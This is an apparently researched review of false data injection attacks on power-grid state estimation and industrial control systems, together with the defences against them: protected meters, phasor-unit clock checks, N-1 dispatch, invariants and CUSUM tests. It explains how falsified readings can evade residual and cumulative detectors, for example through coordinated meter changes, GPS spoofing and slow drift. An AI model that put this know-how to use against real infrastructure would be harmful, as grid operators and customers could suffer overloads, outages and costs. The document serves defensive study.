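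An attacker may have to take over fewer devices than there are meters to falsify. A remote terminal unit normally collects all the readings in a substation and sends them to the control centre, so an attacker who takes over that unit can change all of them. The seven readings around a bus with two lines come from only three buses, so if each bus has its own terminal unit, the attacker has to take over three devices.

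The index also leaves out attacks that set off the alarm but make the wrong meter look faulty. In the four-meter loop, every reading has an index of 3, but two false line readings were enough to make the program discard the generator's accurate reading and accept the rest. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) calls this a data framing attack and notes that researchers devised it to get around the limit set by the security index.

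### The index on control-room software

Teixeira and colleagues calculated the index for the readings in their 27-bus network, using the meters their control-room software was set up to read. About a third of the readings had an index of 3 or 4, another third had an index between 6 and 10, and the rest had an index above 20 or no limit.

An unlimited index means that no set of false readings can change the target without affecting the residual. This can happen when the software treats some values as fixed instead of taking them from meters, such as the zero injection at a bus with no generator or customers. An attacker cannot falsify that value by tampering with a meter, so any set of false readings that would require a different value there fails the check.

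The line in the experiment had an index of 7, and the seven readings came from five substations. When falsified together, these readings passed with an error of 150 MW, about five times the size at which the software removed a lone false reading. The lone reading also had less effect before the software detected it, because the accurate readings around it pulled the estimate back towards the true value.

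An attacker who controls fewer meters than the index requires can therefore still falsify some readings undetected by keeping the error within the tolerance the test allows for ordinary meter noise. Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the estimated state has an upper limit. In the linear model, this limit disappears once the attacker controls a complete set of meters.

The one visible effect of the false readings in the control room was an increase in warnings from the software's contingency analysis, which predicts what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. It gave 2 warnings before the attack and 27 when the error reached 150 MW. Teixeira and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came partly from the crude model they had used to calculate the false readings. They noted that the warnings might lead an operator to take corrective action. A sudden jump in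 warnings might also make an operator suspicious, but the experiment did not test this because nobody was operating the simulated grid.

The attacker in this experiment had access to several substations and detailed knowledge of the network. Teixeira and colleagues thought someone with those resources could probably do more damage in other ways. Their results are good evidence that the software would accept the false data, but provide little evidence about how likely anyone is to attempt this.

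### More meters or protected meters

Operators can raise the index by installing more meters. The three-line loop has six places to measure, one on each line and one at each bus. With meters at all six, every reading has an index of 5, compared with 2 when only the lines have meters, but five matching false readings would still pass.

The same happened on the larger network. Teixeira and colleagues recalculated the index as if the operator had installed every possible meter. The index values rose, but every reading with a finite index still had one.

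Extra meters can also force the attacker to make larger changes. Sandberg and colleagues defined a second index for this, the total megawatts an attacker must add or subtract across all readings for each megawatt of error in the target. They found that high redundancy raised this total even where the attacker had to falsify fairly few readings. An AC estimator is more likely to expose large changes.

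Undetectable falsification is impossible in the linear model if the right meters are protected, meaning that the attacker is assumed to be unable to alter their readings. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, proved that it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of "basic measurements", a set that could determine the whole state by itself. An undetectable falsification has the form *Hc*, and its entries for the protected meters must all be zero. If those meters determine the state, then *c*, the change in the estimated state, must also be zero, so there is no falsification.

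In the loop, protecting the meters for *P*₁₂ and *P*₂₃ is enough to prevent undetected falsification, which six ordinary meters cannot do. The sum of the two protected readings gives the correct value for *P*₁₃, so a false reading on that line can be detected. Protecting only *P*₁₂ lets the attacker change the other two readings together without detection.

The number of meters to protect equals the number of state variables, so it depends on the number of buses, not the number of meters installed. Dán and Sandberg needed to protect 13 of 54 meters on the 14-bus grid. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, studied the same grid with only 17 meters and also needed to protect 13. For a model as large as MISO's in 2015, the rule would require protecting more than 54,000 meters.

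An operator who cannot protect that many meters can still block the attacks that need the fewest false readings. In Sanjab and colleagues' version of the grid, an attacker could succeed with as few as two false readings. Protecting 3 of the 17 meters stopped every attack on fewer than three readings, although larger attacks remained possible.

The benefit of protecting meters depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Dán and Sandberg found that protecting a single meter usually made little difference, and made the easiest attack harder only if that meter was one of the four involved in it. They then compared two ways of adding protection step by step. The first aimed to raise the average difficulty of an attack, but left the easiest attack unchanged until more than eight meters were protected. The second focused on the easiest attacks and raised the minimum difficulty sooner. Both achieved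 complete protection at 13 meters, so starting with partial protection does not increase the number of meters an operator must eventually protect.

Protecting whole substations requires far fewer sites. If securing a substation's terminal unit secures all its readings, four substations are enough for the 14-bus grid. Dán and Sandberg proved that every unprotected substation must be next to a protected one, or an attacker could shift the angle there without touching any protected reading. But meeting this condition does not guarantee full protection. They give two sets of four substations that meet it, and only one stops every attack. On the 118-bus grid, their two methods needed 34 and 37 substations. Partial protection was also less useful at the substation level, because some attacks still involved only a few substations even when protection was almost complete.

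Some parts of a grid matter more than others, so an operator may want to secure only certain state variables. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, look for the smallest set of meters that must be protected to secure them. An attacker can still falsify other parts of the estimate, but not the chosen variables.

Even full protection has limits. An unprotected meter can still report small errors that look like ordinary noise. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can only alter readings. If the attacker can also block them, a grid with fewer than half of its readings secured is always vulnerable, according to *Optimal Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015). A meter's security also depends on how it is protected. Dán and Sandberg had encryption in mind, which does not protect the sensor itself.

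### Phasor units and their clocks

If a phasor measurement unit measures the voltage at its bus and the current on each connected line, the estimator can use the properties of those lines to calculate the angles at the neighbouring buses. A few secured phasor units can therefore replace many secured power meters. Hendrickx and colleagues list these units and encryption among the protections that the security index could help an operator place.

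Phasor measurement units are vulnerable because they set their clocks by satellite signals. The review *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) reports that about 1,800 of these units were operating in the North American grid in 2017. An attacker who transmits imitation satellite signals, a technique known as spoofing, can shift a unit's clock without entering the substation or breaking its cryptography.

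A phasor unit measures angles against a reference wave that it generates from its own clock. If the clock is wrong by *τ* seconds, every angle it reports is wrong by 360*fτ* degrees, where *f* is the grid frequency. An error of one millisecond rotates the angles by 18 degrees at 50 hertz (Provan and Zhu, 2026, *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks*) and by almost 22 degrees at 60 hertz. Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler (2012), in *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks*, tested actual units and found that even an error of a few tens of microseconds was enough to exceed the phase error the relevant standard allows.

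Spoofing makes forgery easier because one false clock shifts all of a unit's angles together. The voltages and currents rotate by the same amount, so they remain consistent with each other, and the power calculated from them is unchanged because it depends on the angle between voltage and current. The error shows up only when the unit's readings are compared with those from other equipment. In the AC loop, where each line can carry at most 100 MW, a false angle difference of 18 degrees would imply a flow of 31 MW on a line that carried nothing. An ordinary power meter on that line would read zero, so phasor units are safer when operators keep the older meters as a cross-check.

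A satellite receiver's own accuracy estimate does not reliably warn of spoofing. Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed recordings from a 2024 field campaign in Norway in which organisers spoofed commercial satellite receivers. One receiver continued to report an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better even once its time was wrong by about 1.01 milliseconds, an error about 20,000 times larger.

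A consistency check would have revealed the problem. Each satellite signal gives its own estimate of the receiver's clock error, and under normal conditions these estimates agreed to within about 22 nanoseconds. During the attack they drifted apart, and the disagreement passed an alarm limit of 110 nanoseconds about 17 minutes into the recording, some four minutes before the false signal took over completely. A second test compared the satellite time with the receiver's own clock and added up the differences, but it raised an alarm only after the error reached 993 microseconds. Baweja explains that a sufficiently slow drift can evade this kind of test indefinitely, because the receiver keeps adjusting its clock to match the false signal.

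The first check worked because the spoofer did not imitate all the satellites perfectly, and a better imitation might have passed it. The recording also came from a positioning receiver, not a grid clock, but it is still direct evidence that a receiver can report excellent accuracy while its time is badly wrong.

Provan and Zhu studied how a defender could use clocks that do not depend on satellites. In their example, a generator has separated from the main grid, and a controller keeps it in step so that it can reconnect at any moment. The controller compares readings from two phasor units, one on each side of an open breaker. If the units' clocks disagree by 0.56 milliseconds, the generator can be 10 degrees out of step while the readings match perfectly, and reconnecting it then could cause damage.

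Without other information, a drifting clock on the grid side looks like a small change in grid frequency, and one on the generator side looks like a change in load. A good local oscillator makes these innocent explanations less plausible, because it would have to have drifted by the same amount if the satellite time were correct. The defender also checks both clocks against an independent time source at regular intervals. Provan and Zhu calculated how long those intervals could be if every successful attack had to leave a set amount of statistical evidence. Evaluating all the monitors together allowed intervals up to 8.4 times as long as checking each one separately. This result comes from a model of one 50-hertz system and assumes a test designed for the particular attack. They leave a single test for unknown attacks to future work.

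### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with access to ten meters gains little without knowing which ten to change and what values they should report. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the attacker works this out from *H*, and constructing *H* requires knowing the layout and line properties of the whole grid.

Later research found that the attacker needs less information. Teixeira and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the false readings for one area remain valid when the grid changes somewhere else. In *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (2019), Margossian, Sayed and colleagues showed on the 14-bus grid that knowing one section can be enough for an attack that the residual test does not detect. Sanjab and colleagues identified which groups of readings were vulnerable using a diagram of the grid and the locations of its meters, without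 the properties of the lines.

Past readings can replace even more of this knowledge. In the three-line loop, the flows change with customers' power use but always satisfy *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃. An attacker with enough past readings could find this pattern without knowing anything about the lines. In 2014, Kim, Tong and Thomas applied the same idea to larger grids, extending earlier attacks to cases where the attacker does not know the grid's parameters or layout.

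These early methods suited the linear model, so an attacker who didn't know the grid's parameters might still fail against an AC estimator.

In February 2026, Xiao and Weng showed in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that this is not a dependable defence. They trained a model on past readings and gave it the general form of the AC equations, which is the same for every grid, but not the properties of any particular line. They used the model to produce false readings for six simulated grids with between 14 and 200 buses. A residual test set to accept 95% of genuine readings accepted 95.1% of the false ones at their standard size of change. A detector that had learned the normal pattern from past readings accepted 96.9% of the false readings.

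The attack became less successful as the changes grew. The residual test accepted 97.0% of the false readings when the changes were a tenth of the standard size, and 92.4% when three times the standard size. Success also fell when Xiao and Weng reduced the training data from 1,440 sets of readings to 144. In a separate test on the 14-bus grid, they limited how many readings the attacker could alter. Success fell gradually as they lowered the limit, then sharply below a certain number, so an attacker who learned from data still needed access to enough meters.

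All of these readings came from simulations, although the changes in demand followed real records from a power company in Pittsburgh. The attacker also needs many past readings from the target grid. Xiao and Weng consider this plausible because power companies increasingly send such data to outside firms for analysis, and it could leak in transit or storage. Operators should therefore treat their archives of old readings as sensitive. Old readings become less useful to an attacker whenever the grid's layout changes, and an operator can deliberately change the grid's electrical parameters to the same effect.

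Xiao and Weng tested each set of readings separately and did not look for patterns over time. Counting alarms over a day could expose the larger falsifications. With an estimator that runs every minute, false readings that pass 92.4% of the time would set off about 109 alarms a day, compared with the usual 72. No single alarm would reveal the attack, but if the runs are independent, the increase of 37 is more than four times the usual random variation. At the standard size of change, the expected number is about 71, so counting alarms would not help.

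## What false readings can do to a working grid

A wrong estimate causes harm only if a person, a dispatch program or an automatic controller acts on it in a way that overloads equipment, cuts off customers or costs money. When Teixeira and colleagues misreported the power flow on one line by 150 MW, the visible result was a longer list of warnings. Whether false readings lead to anything worse depends on what the control centre does with the estimate and how close to its limits the grid is already running.

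### From the estimate to the generators

*N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a modern control centre typically uses the state estimate. The estimate gives the voltages and, because the control centre knows each generator's output, the demand at each bus. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each component in turn, such as a line or a transformer. It calculates where the power would flow instead and lists everything that would approach or exceed its limit.

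The last step is dispatch, which sets the output of each generator. The dispatch program finds the cheapest combination that meets demand and keeps every flow within its limit, in normal operation and in the cases on the contingency list. It also accounts for how fast generators can change their output and keeps some capacity in reserve.

Grid operators aim for N-1 reliability, which means that a grid of *N* components can lose any one of them without exceeding a limit elsewhere. Lines have a normal rating and a higher short-term rating that applies after a failure, which Chu and colleagues set at 115% of the normal one.

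Many studies of false data use a simplified dispatch that enforces limits only while every component is working. The three-line loop shows why this matters. Suppose the loop has a cheap generator at bus 1 and an expensive one at bus 3, and customers use 40 MW at bus 2 and 100 MW at bus 3. Each line can carry 60 MW normally and 69 MW for a short time after a failure.

Simplified dispatch runs the cheap generator at 110 MW, which fills the line from bus 1 to bus 3, and takes the other 30 MW from the expensive one. Suppose false readings make 6 MW of bus 3's demand appear at bus 2, and the flow readings are falsified to match. Total demand looks the same, but the line appears to carry only 58 MW when it is still full. Dispatch raises the cheap generator to 113 MW to use the apparent spare capacity. The estimated flow is then exactly at the line's limit, while the real flow is 62 MW.

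| Dispatch and readings (MW) | Cheap generator | Expensive generator | Estimated flow, bus 1 to 3 | Real flow, bus 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, true readings | 110 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Simplified, false readings | 113 | 27 | 60 | 62 |
| N-1 for lines, true readings | 69 | 71 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| N-1 for lines, false readings | 69 | 71 | 30.7 | 32.7 |

N-1 dispatch must allow for the loss of the line from bus 1 to bus 2. The direct line would then carry all of the cheap generator's output, so that generator cannot exceed 69 MW. This limit does not depend on where the customers are, so the false readings do not change the dispatch. The estimate is still wrong by 2 MW, but the real flow on the line is little more than half its limit. This margin is expensive because the costly generator supplies 71 MW instead of 30 MW.

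### Overloaded lines

A load redistribution attack falsifies data so that demand appears to move between buses while the total stays the same. It is dangerous because an overloaded line may disconnect and push its power onto others. According to *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020), several such disconnections can lead to widespread power cuts if nobody corrects the problem quickly.

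Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, looked for the worst overloads on a 24-bus test grid with simplified dispatch. Their attacker could change every meter, but they capped the change in demand at each bus because large changes would look suspicious. None of their 38 attack scenarios overloaded the target line at normal line ratings, but some did when they halved all the ratings. They tested one of the successful attacks on a full AC model, with changes in demand of up to 30%, and it overloaded the target line and three others. For this test, they had to relax some of the halved ratings by hand because the AC dispatch program does not always reach a solution.

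*Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on a 118-bus test grid and a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid, again with simplified dispatch. The attacks could overload almost every line that was already full. The exceptions were lines that formed the only connection to a bus with a generator and no customers. The flow on such a line equals the generator's output, which the control centre knows, so false demand readings cannot disguise it. Lowering the ratings of all lines together increased the worst overload on a full line.

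### Distorted prices

False readings can also cost money without overloading anything. In many electricity markets, the price at each bus is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. Suppose the loop's cheap generator costs $20 per megawatt-hour and the expensive one $50. Under simplified dispatch, the line from bus 1 to bus 3 is full, so an extra megawatt at bus 3 must come from the expensive generator. The price there is therefore $50. If false readings make the line appear to have room, the calculated price falls to $20.

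*Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price* (Jia, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proved that in a simplified market model, prices depend only on which lines the estimate shows as at capacity. An error in the estimated flows, however large, affects prices in this model only if it adds a line to that list or removes one. A single such change can alter prices across the grid.

In simulations of the worst cases on grids of 14 and 118 buses, false meter readings had less influence on the larger grid when both grids had the same level of redundancy. False breaker positions had more influence than false meter readings. If the control centre's data show a working line as disconnected, the centre calculates prices for the wrong network, even if its voltage estimates are correct. With an AC estimator, false breaker data combined with meter readings altered to match changed prices by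 an average of 95% on the smaller grid and 77% on the larger one. The attacker could alter the meters on only two lines of the smaller grid and three of the larger.

These percentages are worst cases for grids with partly arbitrary generator costs and line limits. Jia and colleagues also left out contingency limits, and they noted that real operators may calculate prices from a dispatch planned five minutes ahead. The finding about breaker data is more likely to hold in real markets than the exact figures are.

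### The Texas test

In 2020, Chu and colleagues studied overloads again, this time with full contingency analysis and N-1 dispatch. They used a synthetic test grid covering Texas, with 2,000 buses, 3,210 lines and transformers, and 432 generators.

They first tried attacks designed for simplified dispatch. At the hour of highest demand, the busiest branch was a transformer at 76.72% of its rating. The attacker's calculations predicted an overload there for every attack size they tried, but the real flow did not change. As in the loop, other limits already determined the dispatch, so making this transformer look less busy did not lead the program to send more power through it. Attacks on the five busiest branches all failed in much the same way.

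Next they gave the attacker complete knowledge of the control centre's programs, including the limits, reserve rules and warning thresholds. Even then they found no attack that overloaded any of those five branches in normal operation, although they allowed the apparent demand at each bus to change by up to 90%. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, raised that allowance to 100%. The predicted flow on the busiest branch then reached 102% of its limit, but the false readings set off 3,197 warnings and 24,773 violations in contingency analysis, which an operator could hardly miss.

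The attacker did better with overloads that would occur only after a specific component failed. Before any attack, contingency analysis listed 25 cases in which a failure would bring another branch above 90% of its short-term rating. With changes in demand limited to 10% at each bus, the attacker could turn 8 of the 25 into overloads. These were on seven lines, one of which would overload under two different failures. All but one of the overloads exceeded the limit by no more than 10%.

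In the worst case, the operator's screen showed no violations, even though the target line would have reached 112% of its short-term rating after the failure. The false readings also hid four other violations. They had removed the grid's N-1 reliability, and no one in the control room could see this.

Such an attack needs far more access than falsifying one angle on Liu and colleagues' 300-bus grid, which usually took about ten meters. A medium-sized version of the worst Texas attack changed the estimated state at 250 buses and required control of the readings at more than 800 buses, about 40% of the grid. The attacker has to spread small changes this widely because large changes at a few buses would stand out.

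The two versions of the study disagree about how serious this is. The 2019 version says a sophisticated attacker could plausibly cause the necessary failure or learn when one was likely. The 2020 version argues that anyone able to disconnect a chosen line could disconnect several and would not need false readings. It adds that an overloaded line takes time to heat up and disconnect, so operators may restore the failed component first.

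The later argument is convincing for sabotage but weaker for accidents. Storms and faults also disconnect lines, which is why operators plan for such failures. An attacker could wait for a suitable failure, but would meanwhile have to keep the readings from hundreds of buses consistent as demand and the network's layout changed.

Operators can also add margin on vulnerable lines. Chu and colleagues suggest lowering the permitted flow on these lines so that even a hidden overload stays within the real limit. *An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool* (Kaviani and Hedman, 2020) proposes lowering it only when a monitoring program flags an attack. The system then estimates the true demand and adds flow limits to dispatch. Kaviani and Hedman tested it on the Polish model with many random attacks. A temporary margin costs less than a permanent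 one, but it depends on detecting the attack.

### Grids with less room

The Texas result is good evidence that N-1 dispatch blocks many attacks that work in theory. But it comes from one synthetic grid on which no branch was above 77% of its rating, even at peak demand. The search method Chu and colleagues used is also not guaranteed to find the worst attack, so somewhat larger overloads may be possible. The earlier studies suggest that the result would be less favourable on a more heavily loaded grid, though they did not use N-1 dispatch.

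Data centres are adding to the load in some places, including Virginia, where *Bit2Watt* (2026) reports that they use 25.6% of the electricity. *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) warns that sudden swings in their demand strain transmission capacity and cause congestion. Data centres can also amplify a single failure. In July 2024, a disturbance on the transmission network in the Virginia area led data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, which removed a large block of demand from the grid. A contingency analysis that simulated only the loss of a line would have missed most of that event, even with accurate readings.

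The studies of overloads assume that the control centre knows each generator's output, because staff can check a suspicious reading with the power station's control room. Small solar plants often have no such direct link, so *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (Verma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who can falsify solar output as well as demand on a 118-bus grid.

The attack creates false overloads instead of hiding real ones. Dispatch responds by using more expensive generators and cutting off some customers to relieve lines that are not overloaded. In the worst hour of the main case, operating costs rose by about $24,000, or 18%, and customers lost 126 MW of supply, about 3% of total demand. At night, when there was no solar output to falsify, they lost 76 MW.

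These numbers probably overstate the risk. The attacker could change each demand and solar reading by up to 50%, compared with 10% in the main Texas tests, and the dispatch model had no N-1 limits. The spare capacity that N-1 limits provide is less help against a false overload, though, because the harm comes from the operator's response. The Texas study measured only real overloads, so it does not show how well N-1 dispatch would limit the harm from false ones.

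### Harm within seconds

Dispatch takes minutes, but some controllers act on readings much faster. Automatic generation control adjusts generators every few seconds to keep the grid at its normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America. Some grids also have wide-area control, which uses phasor measurement units in different regions to damp slow power swings between those regions.

Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, simulated false readings sent to these controllers while demand briefly jumped. Without an attack, the frequency stayed below 60.5 hertz, the level at which protective relays start to disconnect equipment. With an attack designed to stay within a fixed limit on how fast readings could change, the average frequency reached that level in about 7 seconds on a 39-bus grid and 10 seconds on a 118-bus grid.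 Limits learned from normal operation delayed this by 5 to 10 seconds but never prevented it, because they restricted only how much a reading could change in one control cycle and so allowed it to drift over many cycles.

This harm differs from the one Chu and colleagues studied, and N-1 dispatch was not designed to stop it. Spare line capacity does not correct a controller that is pushing the frequency the wrong way, and an operator has almost no time to intervene. However, the simulation assumed an attacker with access to several generators' control signals and detailed knowledge of the grid. It left out communication delays and what happened after the relays acted.

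### Local networks with few meters

The studies so far concern transmission grids, which carry power over long distances and have many meters. Distribution networks, which deliver power to homes and businesses, usually have far fewer meters, so operators fill the gaps with estimates called pseudo-measurements. *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) notes that pseudo-measurements are typically the main source of uncertainty in the estimate of the network's state, and that their errors do not follow the normal distribution that estimators usually assume.

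The residual test is weaker when a meter can be checked only against a pseudo-measurement. Suppose the meter has a standard deviation of 1 kW and the pseudo-measurement of the same flow has a standard deviation of 20 kW. The two have to differ by about 39 kW to trigger a 95% test, so an attacker could falsify this one reading by tens of kilowatts, without altering anything else, and often go unnoticed.

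Many local networks are also radial, so each customer has only one path to the supply and lacks the kind of margin that protected the Texas grid. The most immediate risk is to voltage. Solar panels connect through inverters, which can raise or lower the local voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power. If an inverter's controller receives a falsely low reading, it will raise a voltage that may already be high. Comparing neighbouring meters helps only if most of them are uncompromised. *DynaTrust-VVC* (2026) points out that several compromised neighbours can corroborate one another's readings, making an attack look like a genuine disturbance.

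In *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks*, Pantazis, Boelen and Chong (2026) derive conditions under which every customer's voltage stays within its limits during any attack up to a stated size, whether or not the attack is detected. An inverter can inject only so much reactive power, which limits what a false reading can make it do. The conditions also cover attacks that alter the inverters' commands, and an operator can check them before connecting the equipment. So far the three have demonstrated the method in simulation on a network of five customers.

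## How industrial plants compare readings with a model of the process

State estimation compares a grid's readings with each other at one moment, which works because the grid has more meters than it needs. A factory or water plant often has only one sensor for each quantity, such as a single level sensor on a tank, so a reading can't be checked directly against others from the same moment, but it can be checked against earlier ones. A tank's level depends on its level a second ago and on how much water has flowed in and out since. A program can use this information to predict the next reading and compare the prediction with the sensor's actual reading.

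Engineers have used models this way for more than four decades to find broken equipment, according to *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, an early version of the survey that Giraldo and colleagues published in 2018. They call the technique analytical redundancy because the model takes the place of a spare sensor. The survey sorts attack-detection schemes by the model used for prediction, the test for raising an alarm, the components that must be trusted, and the measure of success. Designers often don't state which components they trust, but a scheme that relies on the controller's record of its own commands is of little use once an attacker has taken over the controller.

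### Predicting from physical laws

For a tank, the model is a conservation equation: the volume of water changes by the inflow minus the outflow. Urbina and colleagues used it to predict the level of a tank in their plant from its level one second earlier:

*h*(*k*+1) = *h*(*k*) + (*Qᵢₙ* − *Qₒᵤₜ*) / area

Here *h*(*k*) is the level at second *k*, *Qᵢₙ* and *Qₒᵤₜ* are the volumes that flow in and out during that second, and the area is that of the tank's base. Suppose the base is 2 square metres, the inlet valve lets in 1 litre a second and the outlet pump is off. The level should rise by 0.5 mm every second. If the sensor reports a rise of only 0.4 mm, the residual is 0.1 mm.

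To use the equation, a program needs the tank's dimensions and the two flows. It can take the flows from meters or infer them from the controller's commands. Inferring them suits Urbina and colleagues' plant, where the valve and pump are either on or off, so each flow is either constant or zero.

Whether the flows come from meters or commands affects how hard the readings are to forge. If they come from meters, an attacker can falsify the level and the inflow together so that they agree, as at the pipe junction. If they come from commands, a false level has to match the flow the controller ordered, which leaves the attacker much less freedom. But equipment does not always do what the controller orders, so a worn pump or a partly blocked valve will cause false alarms when commands are used. A leak will cause them under either method.

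Most processes involve more than one quantity. A linear state-space model extends the same idea to many:

*x*(*k*+1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*) + *ε*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*) + *e*(*k*)

The list *x* describes the condition of the process, *u* contains the commands, and *y* contains the sensor readings. The table *A* shows how the process changes without new commands, *B* shows the effect of the commands, and *C* shows how each reading depends on the condition of the process. The terms *ε* and *e* are random disturbances and sensor noise. For the tank, *x* is the level, *u* contains the two flows, and *A* and *C* both equal 1.

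The linear grid model, *z* = *Hx* + *e*, has only the second equation. With that equation alone, an attacker could make the readings in the three-line loop jump from one possible state to any other. The first equation requires each state to follow from the previous state and the latest commands.

Engineers fit *A*, *B* and *C* to past data, a process called system identification. A linear model may fit a complicated process poorly. In their first model of the acid-dosing stage, Urbina and colleagues assumed that the pH falls by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the pump switches on, and rises by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switches off, although the real chemistry is highly nonlinear. They later fitted nonlinear models too, which left an attacker less room to act undetected.

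### Predicting from one signal's past

An autoregressive model predicts a reading from earlier readings of the same sensor:

*ŷ*(*k*+1) = *α*₀ + *α*₁*y*(*k*) + *α*₂*y*(*k*−1) + …

The numbers *α*₀, *α*₁ and so on come from fitting the formula to past data. Someone who knows nothing about the plant can do this, so the method is useful when the designers and operators do not cooperate. Urbina and colleagues used it on network traffic they recorded at a working water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. They classed 91.5% of the signals as constant and 5.3% as discrete (switching between a few fixed values). They fitted autoregressive models to the other 3.2%, which varied continuously.

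Autoregressive models ignore the control commands, which is their main weakness. A tank level that rises steadily fits the formula *ŷ*(*k*+1) = 2*y*(*k*) − *y*(*k*−1), which assumes that the level will keep rising at its latest rate. When the sensor starts to report a rise of 0.4 mm a second instead of 0.5, the residual is 0.1 mm for one second. After that, the formula predicts a rise of 0.4 mm, and the residual is zero while the false readings continue. The conservation equation gives a residual of 0.1 mm every second. The autoregressive model also reacts to harmless events. If the controller closes the inlet valve as it should, the level stops rising and the residual is 0.5 mm, five times the residual from the false readings.

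Urbina and colleagues' experiments support this reasoning, since models that included the commands did better than models of the readings alone. The survey found that modelling several related signals together works better than modelling each separately when the commands are unavailable.

### Rules that must always hold

Some plants check readings against simple rules, called invariants, instead of numerical predictions. An invariant is a condition that must hold whenever the plant is in a certain state, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the flow meter must show some flow". *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes a set of invariants for SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design with 42 sensors and actuators in six stages. One invariant requires a pump to be off whenever the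 pressure across a filter is too high.

Other invariants hold in every state. Adepu and Mathur used the conservation equation to estimate the level in each tank, and raised an alarm if the average difference from the sensor's readings exceeded a limit. They added the invariants to the code of the plant's own controllers, which check them in every control cycle.

Invariants are easy to understand, and a broken rule points the operator to particular equipment. But engineers usually have to write each rule by hand from physics and their knowledge of the plant, and *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (2016) warns that rules for expected relationships may miss other patterns in the data.

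Deriving rules from the plant's design is more systematic. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) used SWaT's design to derive one rule for its first stage and another that links three stages. The rules detected both test attacks, but two attacks are too few to show how well the approach works generally. Rules also depend on accurate readings. For example, a rule that blocks a command when a tank is too full works only if the level reading is correct.

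In 2016 and 2017, independent teams put Adepu and Mathur's rules to a harder test by attacking SWaT at organised events. The teams received published descriptions of the defences and earned more points for attacks that got past them. In 2017, a second copy of the rules ran on data from the historian, the server that stores the plant's readings.

| Event | Where the rules ran | Attacks | Detected |
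|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Controllers | 18 | 10 |
| 2017 | Controllers | 31 | 21 |
| 2017 | Historian data | 31 | 24 |

Six of the eight attacks that the rules missed in 2016 did not disturb the treatment process while the teams were watching. One of them blanked an operator's screen. The rules missed the other two because no rule covered filter cleaning or water chemistry. One attacker opened a valve that normally opens only when the plant cleans a filter, and another interfered with a chemical dosing pump.

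In 2017, some teams briefly cut off the readings from a sensor. The controller kept the last value, so the rules kept checking an old reading that looked normal. Adepu and Mathur expect that longer interruptions would have raised an alarm. Three other attacks changed data only at the historian, so the rules in the controllers could not detect them, but the second copy of the rules did.

These results are more convincing than those from tests in which designers attack their own system. But each team had only two or three hours to attack, and many of the attacks just overrode a valve or pump from an operator's screen. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would detect a patient attacker who adjusts false readings to satisfy all of them.

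### Single-step and cumulative tests

The threshold test at the pipe junction is a single-step test. It considers only the latest residual, *r*(*k*) at step *k*, and raises an alarm if |*r*(*k*)| > *τ*, where *τ* is the threshold. A cumulative test also takes account of earlier residuals. The usual form, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *δ*)

*S*(*k*) is the total at step *k*, and it starts at zero. At each step, the program adds the size of the residual, |*r*(*k*)|, and subtracts a fixed allowance, *δ*. The "max" stops the total from falling below zero. If the total exceeds the threshold *τ*, the program raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. Engineers set *δ* above the average size of the residual in normal operation so that ordinary errors do not build up.

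Suppose the tank's sensor has no noise, both tests have a threshold of 5 mm, and *δ* is 0.05 mm. The true level rises by 0.5 mm a second.

| Reported rise (mm a second) | Residual each second (mm) | Error after an hour (mm) | Single-step alarm | Cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.46 | 0.04 | 144 | Never | Never |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 360 | Never | After about 100 seconds, at an error of 10 mm |
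| 0.30 | 0.20 | 720 | Never | After about 34 seconds, at an error of 7 mm |

When the reported rise is 0.4 mm, the single-step test never raises an alarm. Each prediction starts from the last reported level, which is already wrong, so the residual includes only the error added in the latest second. The cumulative test adds 0.1 mm and subtracts 0.05 mm every second, so its total passes 5 mm after about 100 seconds.

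Neither test detects a drift slower than *δ*. At a reported rise of 0.46 mm a second, the cumulative total stays at zero while the error grows by 144 mm an hour. The operator would need to lower *δ* rather than the threshold, and a smaller *δ* requires a more accurate model or a less noisy sensor.

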